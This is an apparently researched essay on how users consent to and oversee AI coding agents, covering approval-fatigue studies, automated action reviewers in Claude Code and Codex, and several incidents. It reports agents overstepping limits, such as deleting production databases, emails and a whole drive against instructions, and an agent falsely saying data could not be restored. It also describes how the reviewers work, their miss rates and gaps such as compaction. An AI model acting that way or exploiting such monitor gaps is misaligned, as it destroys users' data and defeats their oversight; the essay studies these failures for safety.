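In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood the agent's behavior, 24.3% said they partly did and 0.9% said they did not. Almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none, but they had to explain themselves at length, so the two sets of answers aren't directly comparable. The survey results are also in tension with each other, because 62.6% of respondents doubted whether agents were really doing what they claimed to do.

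In the survey, 76.6% of developers said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. Focusing on these requests is a sensible way to cope with a long series of mostly harmless prompts, provided that people can tell which ones matter. Nearly all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds. But read access can expose passwords, and the game's players often missed commands that do this.

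Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how often they approved each of seven types of action without close review. Almost two thirds (64%) often did so for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets or other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were not clearly more careful about approving actions. Among them, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command that copies a password or deletes a file elsewhere may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line records of what changed,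 were, however, less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without close review.

Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The odds were still almost three times as high after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear more stories and see more prompts. This counts against the hope that better-informed users will automatically examine more, though it does not mean that learning about incidents makes people careless.

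### Checking the agent's work

A user who stops reading permission prompts may still plan to catch mistakes by checking the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied 36 people with at least basic Python skills as they used an agent to complete short programming tasks. Some of the agent's solutions were correct, some failed the automatic tests, and others passed but contained a hidden defect. Participants could not finish until the tests passed, but they knew the tests covered only basic functions.

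Participants found and fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In the tasks where they did not, 79% of their confidence ratings were four or five out of five.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, these participants went beyond the compulsory tests, but often what they did could not have revealed the problem. For example, one program ignored refunds that it should have subtracted from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In 23 tasks, participants ran only general checks, such as asking the agent to review its own code. In another five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize what it meant.

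After seeing how their first three solutions had done, participants fixed 51.4% of the hidden defects in the second round, up from 27.8%. They checked about as often as before but chose better checks. Their average confidence hardly changed.

The study is about code review, so its percentages do not apply to permission prompts, but it does show why paying attention to something differs from examining it. A user can read every word of a command without asking the question that would reveal the danger, such as whether a folder contains the only copy of something.

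Watching an agent work has similar limits. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on websites with manipulative features, such as pre-ticked boxes for sharing personal data. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent, on eight others. They supervised by watching a recording, which they could pause or skip to signal disagreement.

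When people supervised the agent, the share who avoided the manipulation rose for ten of the 16 types, stayed at 100% for four and fell for two. With boxes ticked in advance, for example, it rose from 33.3% to 80.0%. Some of the improvement may be due to the agent itself, because Operator had been the most resistant of six agents in an earlier test. Participants also protected themselves by abandoning a task when the agent did something unexpected, even if they had not worked out what was wrong.

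But supervisors noticed manipulation less often. They reported seeing none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when they worked alone, because they tended to look only at the item or page the agent had chosen. One participant had not seen any products other than the one the agent picked. A user in this position can approve a purchase knowing what it is but not what the alternatives were.

One observation favors permission prompts. When Operator explicitly asked for confirmation, such as before placing an order, participants almost always examined the action first. But they faced few such requests, each for an action with an obvious consequence, while a coding agent may ask dozens of times about similar-looking commands.

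Better displays of an agent's activity do not necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 people who checked the work of a computer-use agent. In the first, one participant believed a log entry that the agent had put three items in a shopping cart, when the cart held only two. A redesigned display in the last study helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. It also made them more confident that the agent was right when they missed an error.

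### Does experience help?

Anthropic's February study provides the most evidence on experienced users. Among people who had joined Claude Code since September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

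Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it runs and rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, they have learned where their attention is useful, and turning off the prompts reflects informed trust.

Developers also supervise agents in ways other than answering prompts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four ways they do this: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, 52.3% said they check the result at the end and 50.5% said they set constraints before it starts. A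 developer who ignores the prompts but confines the agent to a sandbox may be better protected than one who reads every prompt.

The same figures also fit a less reassuring account, in which people grow tired of prompts, turn them off and regard this as trust because nothing bad has happened yet. Interruptions would rise even if nobody became more watchful, because users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, while those who have turned off the prompts mainly have to interrupt it. Anthropic mentions two more explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more guidance. Some of the shift may also be people changing a setting they never wanted, since the product then started everyone with manual approval. In addition, people who reach 750 sessions are those who liked the tool enough to keep using it.

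Users' reasons for interrupting help decide between these accounts. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The second, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The other common reasons were that the user had received enough help, wanted to take the next step personally or had changed the requirements. Preventing harm is not a separate reason among these, though some of the corrections may have prevented it. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

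Experienced users therefore seem to supervise, but mainly to keep the work on course. This supports the informed-trust account on the quality of the work, but the evidence on safety favors habit. Wu and colleagues looked for signs that developers who gave agents more autonomy compensated with closer review or additional safeguards, and found none. These developers usually examined the remaining requests less closely. Users are also unlikely to interrupt a command in time if it deletes a folder in under a second.

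In the study of hidden defects by Dissanayake and colleagues, people with more Python experience fixed more of the defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people, so the exact rates are uncertain. Frequent use may teach people how to get work out of an agent but not how to recognize its mistakes.

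Seeing the agent fail may help users catch defects for a short time. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 12 of the 24 tasks that came right after a visible failure. When a correct solution came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so this is only a hint, but it fits the reports of developers who relax as an agent keeps succeeding. A long run of good results gives users some reason to trust the agent, but it also leaves them with less practice at checking its work and less motive to do so.

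When users check less, more depends on whether the agent stops to ask. Anthropic's February study found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments. An agent can't ask about an uncertainty it doesn't recognize, so if it mistakes a shared database for a test copy, it may delete it without asking.

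## What had users been told before agents destroyed their data?

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. Problems with user review, the step at which a person approves the agent's action, contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the action ran without approval, and in 31 the user saw a prompt that did not show what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems.

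The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) came from GitHub issues, where users publicly report faults in a program. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US government database of security flaws. Zhong and colleagues left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as demonstrated attacks and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm.

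These numbers don't measure how often agents destroy data, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without trouble over the same two years. Claude Code accounts for 97 reports and Codex for 61, but the difference may only reflect how many people use each product and where they complain. The study also can't count the harmful actions users prevented by reading a prompt, because users would not have reported most of them. Some duplicates may remain, since a security analysis and a Reddit post on the list appear to describe the same loss of a D: drive.

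The reports are more useful as evidence of what can happen. Among incidents and attacks with known outcomes, 40% caused a loss that nobody could fully reverse, such as the deletion of personal files with no backup. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder to personal files, system files or secrets such as passwords.

### What a prompt can leave out

One report concerns a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. As with `npm test`, a user who approves it authorizes whatever the script contains when it runs. The request looks routine because `setup.py` is a conventional name for a script that installs a package, and the prompt would look the same whether the script copied a few files or sent out the user's passwords. A careful user could read the script first, but it may load other files, and the agent may have just edited it.

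Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. In another example from Zhong and colleagues, a user asks Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt shows a chain of shell commands that checks whether the file exists, edits it and searches the result. It also includes an option to skip future prompts for `sed -i`, which changes files in place. A user who chooses that option also allows similar edits to other files.

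Clearer prompts would not have helped everyone. One user lost configuration files after repeatedly approving `rm -rf` commands without reading the prompts.

Zhong and colleagues recorded what went wrong, whether users noticed and what they recovered, but not what warning each user had seen when choosing an autonomy level. Four well-known incidents provide more detail about what the users believed.

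### Instructions that nothing enforced

In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code, deleted the production database of an application that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the code. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

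Lemkin evidently expected the freeze to hold, but Replit does not seem to have enforced it. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also said the company was developing a "planning-only" mode, in which users could work with the agent without risking live code (Fortune, 2025). In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) blame an overly broad configuration that let the agent change live data during a development task. Neither Lemkin's quoted posts nor Masad's reply mentions an autonomy level or a warning that the agent could change live data.

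The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback worked. Press coverage emphasized the agent's statement that it had "panicked", but a model generates such explanations after the event. They are weak evidence of why it acted, especially since this agent was wrong about whether the data could be restored, which was much easier to check.

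In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. She had told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to", according to TechBriefly (2026). The agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox before she connected her real one. As Krebs on Security (2026) described, she ordered it to stop but could not halt it from her phone and had to run to the computer where it was working.

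The failure occurred during compaction, according to LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error*. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long session the software replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The agent had successfully followed her instruction for weeks, but that did not show the instruction would remain in a longer session.

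Yue works on AI safety, so she probably knew that agents make mistakes, but she apparently did not expect that her instruction could disappear. The published accounts do not mention a permission setting or a warning from OpenClaw, and they do not establish whether she got the messages back.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, uses Yue's case to distinguish an instruction from an enforced boundary. An instruction is text the model reads, and it works only if the model follows it. A boundary is a check by other software that blocks a forbidden action even if the model attempts it. A user can set the same limit either way. A read-only login to Yue's messages, for example, would have been a boundary, and would have stayed in force even after the model lost her instruction.

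Models failed to follow explicit instructions in 56 of the 290 reports. Zhong and colleagues found that the model ignored an instruction in 38 of these and that the instruction had dropped out of its context in 28, with some overlap. They point out that a better model alone can't solve the problem of dropped instructions. Many products also let users write standing rules in a file, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`, but these rules work only if the model follows them. Wang and colleagues call this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". That fairly describes the user's guarantees, though it is somewhat too harsh, since models follow most instructions most of the time.

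An official setting is more reliable than an instruction typed in the chat, but it can have gaps. In 77 reports, restrictions on the agent's built-in file tools did not apply to shell commands, so an agent that could not read a file with those tools could still read it through the shell. One user reported that Claude Code's VS Code extension ran every shell command without asking, although the user had chosen a level that required approval. If that report is accurate, the user understood the setting correctly, but the product did not work as described.

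### An access token with no warning

The best-documented later case involves PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026). On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. It tried to fix a problem with a login by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, and that volume held the live database.

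The agent deleted the data using an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it had found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. He says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data, and that he would never have stored it if he had known.

Crane also says every Railway token had full powers. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputes this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying the company offered narrower tokens. But he concedes that the process for creating a token "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". By both accounts, Crane was not clearly told how much power he was granting. Railway's website might have given users a false sense of safety, because they had 48 hours to undo a deletion made there, while a deletion requested by a program took effect immediately.

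The project's rules also gave Crane reason to feel safe, because they prohibited the agent from running destructive commands without an explicit request. He later told ABC News, "I thought we were protected" (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*). In his own account, he concluded that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing".

Crane does not say which approval mode Cursor was using, or whether it showed a prompt before the deletion. A prompt with the full command would have included the word `volumeDelete`, which might have alarmed an attentive user. But the command identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which did not indicate that it held live customer data.

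PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. According to Leib, Railway then recovered all the data from its own backups within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. But this was on Sunday, two days after the deletion. On Saturday, customers had arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane had spent the day reconstructing reservations from payment records and emails. The deletion had therefore already disrupted people who had not agreed to the risk of using the agent.

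### A drive lost in Turbo mode

The user's autonomy level is known in only one of the four incidents. In November 2025, a Greek photographer and graphic designer identified in the press as Tassos M was using Google's Antigravity in Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. He wanted a program to sort his photographs by rating, and he told The Register that he was not a developer (*Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence*, 2025).

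The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\` while clearing the project's cache of temporary files, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. The command deletes everything on the D: drive, and its `/q` option turns off Windows' confirmation prompt. In their list, Zhong and colleagues attribute the mistake to how the agent handled quotation marks in a file path. If so, the agent was attempting the right task but formatted the command wrongly, an error that a user would have struggled to predict.

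Tassos asked the agent whether he had ever given it permission to delete all the files on the drive. In Manson and O'Neill's terms, he had waived only the norm of asking first when he chose Turbo mode, and his one relevant request was about the project's cache. He still accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool.

The Register does not report what Google displayed when Tassos turned on Turbo mode. He may have seen a warning that did not mention deletion, or one that did, which he thought unlikely to matter. Windows Central noted that Google had advertised Antigravity as "built for user trust", including for hobbyists. A newcomer could therefore easily have expected more protection than Turbo mode provided. Tassos couldn't recover the deleted files, but most were backed up on another drive. Google said it was investigating.

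In a later post titled *CRITICAL BUG*, a user on Google's forum said Antigravity had deleted their entire C: drive on July 21, 2026. This single account is unconfirmed, so it adds little to the earlier case.

### What failed in each case

| Case | Level in force | Warning shown | What the user believed | What the user recovered | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Not stated | None mentioned | The code freeze would hold | The database | Instruction not enforced |
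| OpenClaw | Not stated | None mentioned | The agent would wait for approval | Not established | Instruction not enforced |
| PocketOS | Not stated | None about the token's powers, according to Crane | The token could only manage web addresses, and the project's rules gave protection | All the data, after two days | No warning, and instruction not enforced |
| Antigravity | Turbo mode | Not stated | The agent would clear only the project's cache | Most files, from a separate backup | Unclear: the warning did not name the harm, or the user discounted it |

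None of the four incidents clearly shows a user who understood a warning and discounted it. One of Zhong and colleagues' reports comes closer. A Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user could tell from the protection's name what it prevented, and seems to have accepted the risk for one small job without expecting to lose so much.

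The label "accept edits" does not mention deleting files. In another report, a Claude Code user in that mode asked the agent to display a command, but the agent ran a deletion command instead and removed an unrelated media file.

These incidents became news partly because of who was involved and how much they lost, so they do not show which kind of failure is most common. They do suggest a limit to what better warnings about autonomy levels could achieve. Lemkin, Yue and Crane all relied on instructions they had written themselves. Most autonomy warnings describe what the agent may do without asking. A user could fully understand such a warning and still believe that their own instruction to "confirm before acting" was binding.

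### Harm within the permissions granted

An agent can also do harm without exceeding its technical permissions. Turbo mode allowed Antigravity to run a deletion command, and Railway's system accepted a valid token. *Babysitting AI Agents*, by Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), offers a term for such cases. It defines a "delegation failure" as behavior that departs from how the user expected the agent to carry out the task.

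Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents from January 2025 to June 2026. They used a language model to help build a taxonomy of 23 kinds of failure, and then to find 6,623 examples in the posts. Four of the kinds bear directly on permissions:

- Instruction violation (863 examples): the agent breaks an explicit requirement about how to work, such as "ask before editing".
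- Unsanctioned scope expansion (498): it takes on work or changes files outside the agreed task.
- Under-escalation (276): it takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse step when it should have asked first.
- Security circumvention (88): it bypasses or disables a safety control.

Of these, only security circumvention requires the agent to get past a control; the others can happen while the agent acts within its permissions. Under-escalation is especially relevant to bypass mode, because the user has told the product that the agent need not ask but may still expect it to stop before deleting a database. The researchers paraphrase one Reddit user as complaining that Copilot does not pause and ask, as a human developer would.

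The counts do not show how common each failure is. People choose what to post, and the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample. Mittal and colleagues also asked 73 experienced users which failures they had encountered, and the answers were unrelated to how often each failure appeared on Reddit. The taxonomy does not record users' permission settings, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of the harm came from actions those settings allowed.

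The same 73 people rated how serious and how noticeable the failures were, with 14 to 17 people rating each kind. They generally expected more serious failures to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). Under-escalation was among the failures they considered both serious and hard to notice. This makes sense because when an agent doesn't ask, the user gets no prompt that might draw attention to the failure.

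Participants who had experienced a failure most often proposed changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their suggested remedies. Those who had only imagined the failure were more likely to suggest changing permissions. Better instructions may well help, and reports of agents failing to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% to 21% of all failures over the 18 months. But a rule such as "never delete anything without asking" works only if the model follows it, and in a long session the rule could drop out of the context without the user knowing.

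## When a model reviews actions instead, what has the user agreed to?

Lemkin, Yue and Crane had each told an agent what not to do, but the instruction worked only as long as the agent followed it. The automated reviewers in Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review compare the agent's actions with what the user has said and can block an action before it runs. Users of either one authorize a model to decide on most actions instead of approving each one themselves. Whether that agreement is informed depends on what they know about the model.

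### How auto mode decides

Anthropic documents a fixed order of decisions for auto mode. Claude Code stops at the first step that settles the matter:

1. It applies the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule produces a permission prompt, and an allow rule normally lets the action run.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working folder, apart from protected files and the first read outside the folder.
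3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including most shell commands and web requests.
4. If the reviewer blocks the action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason, usually the name of the rule that applied, and the agent can try another approach.

Some allow rules would let commands skip the reviewer, so when a session enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for every `python` command. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode. Narrow rules, such as one for `npm test`, stay in force. For the many users who had written broad rules, auto mode may therefore involve more checking than Manual mode did.

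The review has two stages, according to Anthropic's engineering article. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, erring toward blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a slower second stage, where the model reasons before deciding.

Claude Code sends the reviewer model the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` file and the agent's actions, except simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot argue for its own plan, and the results of earlier commands, which may contain hostile text. Without this material, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent found a job name that the user never mentioned, such as "abc123", in a list or made it up. Anthropic tried including the material, but the reviewer then did worse on a test of overreach. A version that received only the agent's actions missed the fewest dangerous ones, but it also blocked things that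 users had plainly asked for.

By default, the reviewer blocks dozens of kinds of action, including running code straight from the internet, sending sensitive data outside the project, changing live systems, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. It allows some pushes by default, including those to the main branch, which colleagues normally share.

The user sees a notification when the reviewer blocks something, and can approve a retry from a list of recent blocks. After repeated blocks, Claude Code goes back to permission prompts, but approving the prompted action resumes auto mode. If there is nobody to prompt, as may happen in a script, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest. If the reviewer fails to return a decision, Claude Code blocks the action.

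### What Codex sends for review

Auto-review has a narrower job. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Codex keeps the same sandbox and limits, and the reviewer judges only requests to cross them, which would otherwise go to the user. For example, Codex might ask to contact a blocked server, edit a file outside the project or open a new website. In the example of the failing test, the reviewer would judge the installation and the push, but not the edit or the test runs.

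Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permitted 9,280 without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three, which fits OpenAI's estimate that Codex stops about 200 times less often under Auto-review.

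OpenAI gives its reviewer more material than Anthropic does, including the results of earlier commands and the agent's visible messages, but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look things up without changing anything. OpenAI's *running codex safely* says the reviewer can approve low-risk actions, or high-risk ones if the user has authorized them clearly enough. OpenAI designed the reviewer to block leaks of private data, searches for passwords, lasting damage to security settings and destructive actions that may be irreversible.

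After a denial, Codex tells the agent not to use a workaround to get the same result. It ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse. Auto mode also blocks some actions even if the user approves them. Anthropic says the user has to leave auto mode and answer a permission prompt to run one of those actions.

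### How often the reviewers are wrong

Each company has tested its reviewer on several sets of cases. In this table, a miss is a dangerous action that the reviewer allowed, except in the MonitoringBench test, where it is a whole session in which the reviewer blocked nothing.

| Reviewer and date | Test set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
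| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real cases of overreach | Missed 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | Missed 11% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Artificial attacks that Apollo Research inserted into real coding sessions | Missed 7%, down from 12% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Requests to leave the sandbox in OpenAI employees' sessions | Approved 99.1% |
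| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial cases of overreach | Missed 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections in three categories | Missed 0.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | The same, with deletion and data tampering included | Missed 9.8% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | MonitoringBench, hard version | Missed 3.9% |

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate on real overreach "the honest number". It is the most relevant figure for users, but with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also excludes overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic found the cases only when an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterward.

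The 17% miss rate partly reflects a tradeoff between interruption and risk. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the overreach but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the slower stage cut the unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but let more than twice as much overreach through. Anthropic chose this balance on users' behalf, and some users might have preferred a different one.

OpenAI's 99.1% measures convenience more than safety. Trębacz and colleagues compared the reviewer with requests that users had approved, so the figure mainly shows that it rarely blocks what users would allow. They used artificial cases to test safety because OpenAI's own traffic contains too few dangerous ones. They say that most of the actions the reviewer missed in the wider prompt-injection test weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. The 17% and the 9.7% do not show which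 reviewer is better at catching overreach, because the two companies built different tests.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, it caught about half of the withheld attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Anthropic warns against treating the final 7% miss rate as the rate in ordinary use. That figure combines the withheld attacks with the ones Anthropic had seen, so it is probably lower than the miss rate on the withheld attacks alone.

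Anthropic also commissioned a direct comparison from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models tested in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, which had no reviewer. Nearly all of the resistance came from the models, so the test is weak evidence of what auto mode's reviewer adds. It is better evidence for OpenAI's reviewer and sandbox together, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded when the same OpenAI model had full access. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

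Anthropic's comparison of real sessions needs similar care. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto sessions, but the overall rates also depend on how often Anthropic's safety systems flagged each mode. If they flagged auto sessions three times as often as manual ones, serious unrequested harm would be slightly more common in auto mode overall. If they flagged auto sessions less often, auto mode's advantage would be larger than the figures suggest.

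Using a model as the grader could also favor auto mode. The grader had to judge how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, which is much the same judgment the reviewer makes. If both models make the same mistakes about what a user has authorized, the reviewer would allow some unrequested harm and the grader would count it as requested. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested, but that does not rule out either problem. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results.

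### Limits stated in conversation

If a user of auto mode types a limit such as "don't push" or "wait until I review before deploying", the reviewer blocks matching actions even where its default rules would allow them, a check that Lemkin's code freeze lacked. The limit lasts until the user lifts it in a later message, and the agent cannot lift it by deciding that the user's condition has been met.

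But the reviewer finds the limit by rereading the conversation each time, because Claude Code does not store it as a rule. Anthropic acknowledges that compaction can remove the limit from the conversation. Compaction also removed Yue's instruction before OpenClaw deleted her emails. A second model is little help in that situation, because compaction can remove the instruction for both the agent and the reviewer at once.

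Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* recommends an ask rule or a deny rule for a lasting limit. Neither depends on the conversation, and the reviewer cannot override a deny rule. But these rules match commands and file paths, and many of the limits people care about depend on other things. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026), a study of security rules in `CLAUDE.md` files, gives the example "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains. The study used an automatic classifier to estimate that built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the security rules it examined, but human labels suggested that the true share was much lower.

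Users can also write a rule in ordinary language and save it in their settings as a "hard deny", which the reviewer applies whatever the user says later. This keeps the rule from being lost in compaction, though a model still has to interpret it correctly. Under auto mode, the reviewer and the agent both receive the rules in `CLAUDE.md`, so these rules offer more protection than the agent's agreement to follow them would alone.

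The reviewer applies a user's permissions more narrowly than the user's limits. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but "force-push this branch" does. An approval normally covers one action. This standard resembles the ethical principle that people consent to an action under a particular description, and it is stricter than anything the user specified by choosing auto mode.

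But the reviewer often fails to apply it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in March, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat a request to clean up proposed changes as permission for a force-push. Anthropic had not found a change to the reviewer's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good.

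The agent could settle some of these cases by asking what the user meant, but auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's request or a saved set of instructions explicitly relies on them. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which letting coding agents ask for clarification improved their success by up to 74%. Someone who is tired of approving test runs may still want to be asked which of two databases to clear. In auto mode, they give up some of those questions along with the permission prompts, and the warning doesn't mention this.

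### From approving actions to trusting a delegate

A user who relies on an automated reviewer gives consent that resembles the broad consent of biobank donors, which is reasonable only if the donor knows roughly what the oversight committee does. The user most needs to know how often the reviewer is wrong, what rules it applies and which actions it never examines.

Both companies publish error rates, but neither shows users one when they choose a level. A new Claude Code user would have to follow the link in the notice about auto mode, then another to the engineering article, and read down to the results. OpenAI says beside its switch only that the reviewer can make mistakes. A bare percentage might not help much, since a user could easily misread "misses 17%" as the chance that an action will do harm. A vendor could instead say that the reviewer stops most dangerous actions but has let through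 some that users never asked for, and give an example.

The rules are public too. OpenAI publishes its reviewer's full policy with the Codex source code, and Claude Code has a command that prints its rules. Anthropic's documentation of the default blocks is so detailed that few people are likely to read it all, which is Nissenbaum's transparency paradox again. The rules also change. In March, Anthropic listed pushing directly to the main branch among the actions the reviewer would block. By September, it listed pushes to any branch of the working repository as allowed by default, except to branches used to publish or deploy. A user who relied on the March block would have had to read the rules again to learn that it was gone.

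The products exempt different actions from review. Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the working folder because users can inspect them through version control. That reasoning is sound when the project has a recent saved version, but weaker for a folder of documents with none. Auto-review skips whatever the sandbox permits, so an unreviewed command in Codex still can't normally reach the internet or change files outside the working folder. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, so more depends on the reviewer being right. Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

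A user who understands none of this is still better protected in auto mode than in bypass mode. Most users probably expect the agent to stop asking for permission but stick to the task, and the reviewer is meant to enforce that limit. In one case inside Anthropic, an employee asked for read-only access to billing records and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, but the reviewer caught the mismatch. In bypass mode, the user would have expected the same limit, but nothing would have enforced it.

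### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview that users had to turn on. In August it announced that new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from August 14. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its writers checked against the software on November 12, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Scripts still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organizations with a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

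On October 22, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published data come only from Claude Code. Anthropic therefore changed the default for people who use the other apps for email or documents based on evidence about programming. These people may be worse than programmers at judging permission prompts, in which case the reviewer would help them more, but the published data can't confirm this.

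Anthropic argues for the change on the grounds that auto mode protects people better than prompts do, as its experiment with paid testers suggested. Manual mode also drives some people to turn off checks entirely. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers toward turning off checks, and the reviewer has since blocked something in about 10% of the company's sessions. The one-time offer to switch to auto could also move some people from bypass mode to a safer level.

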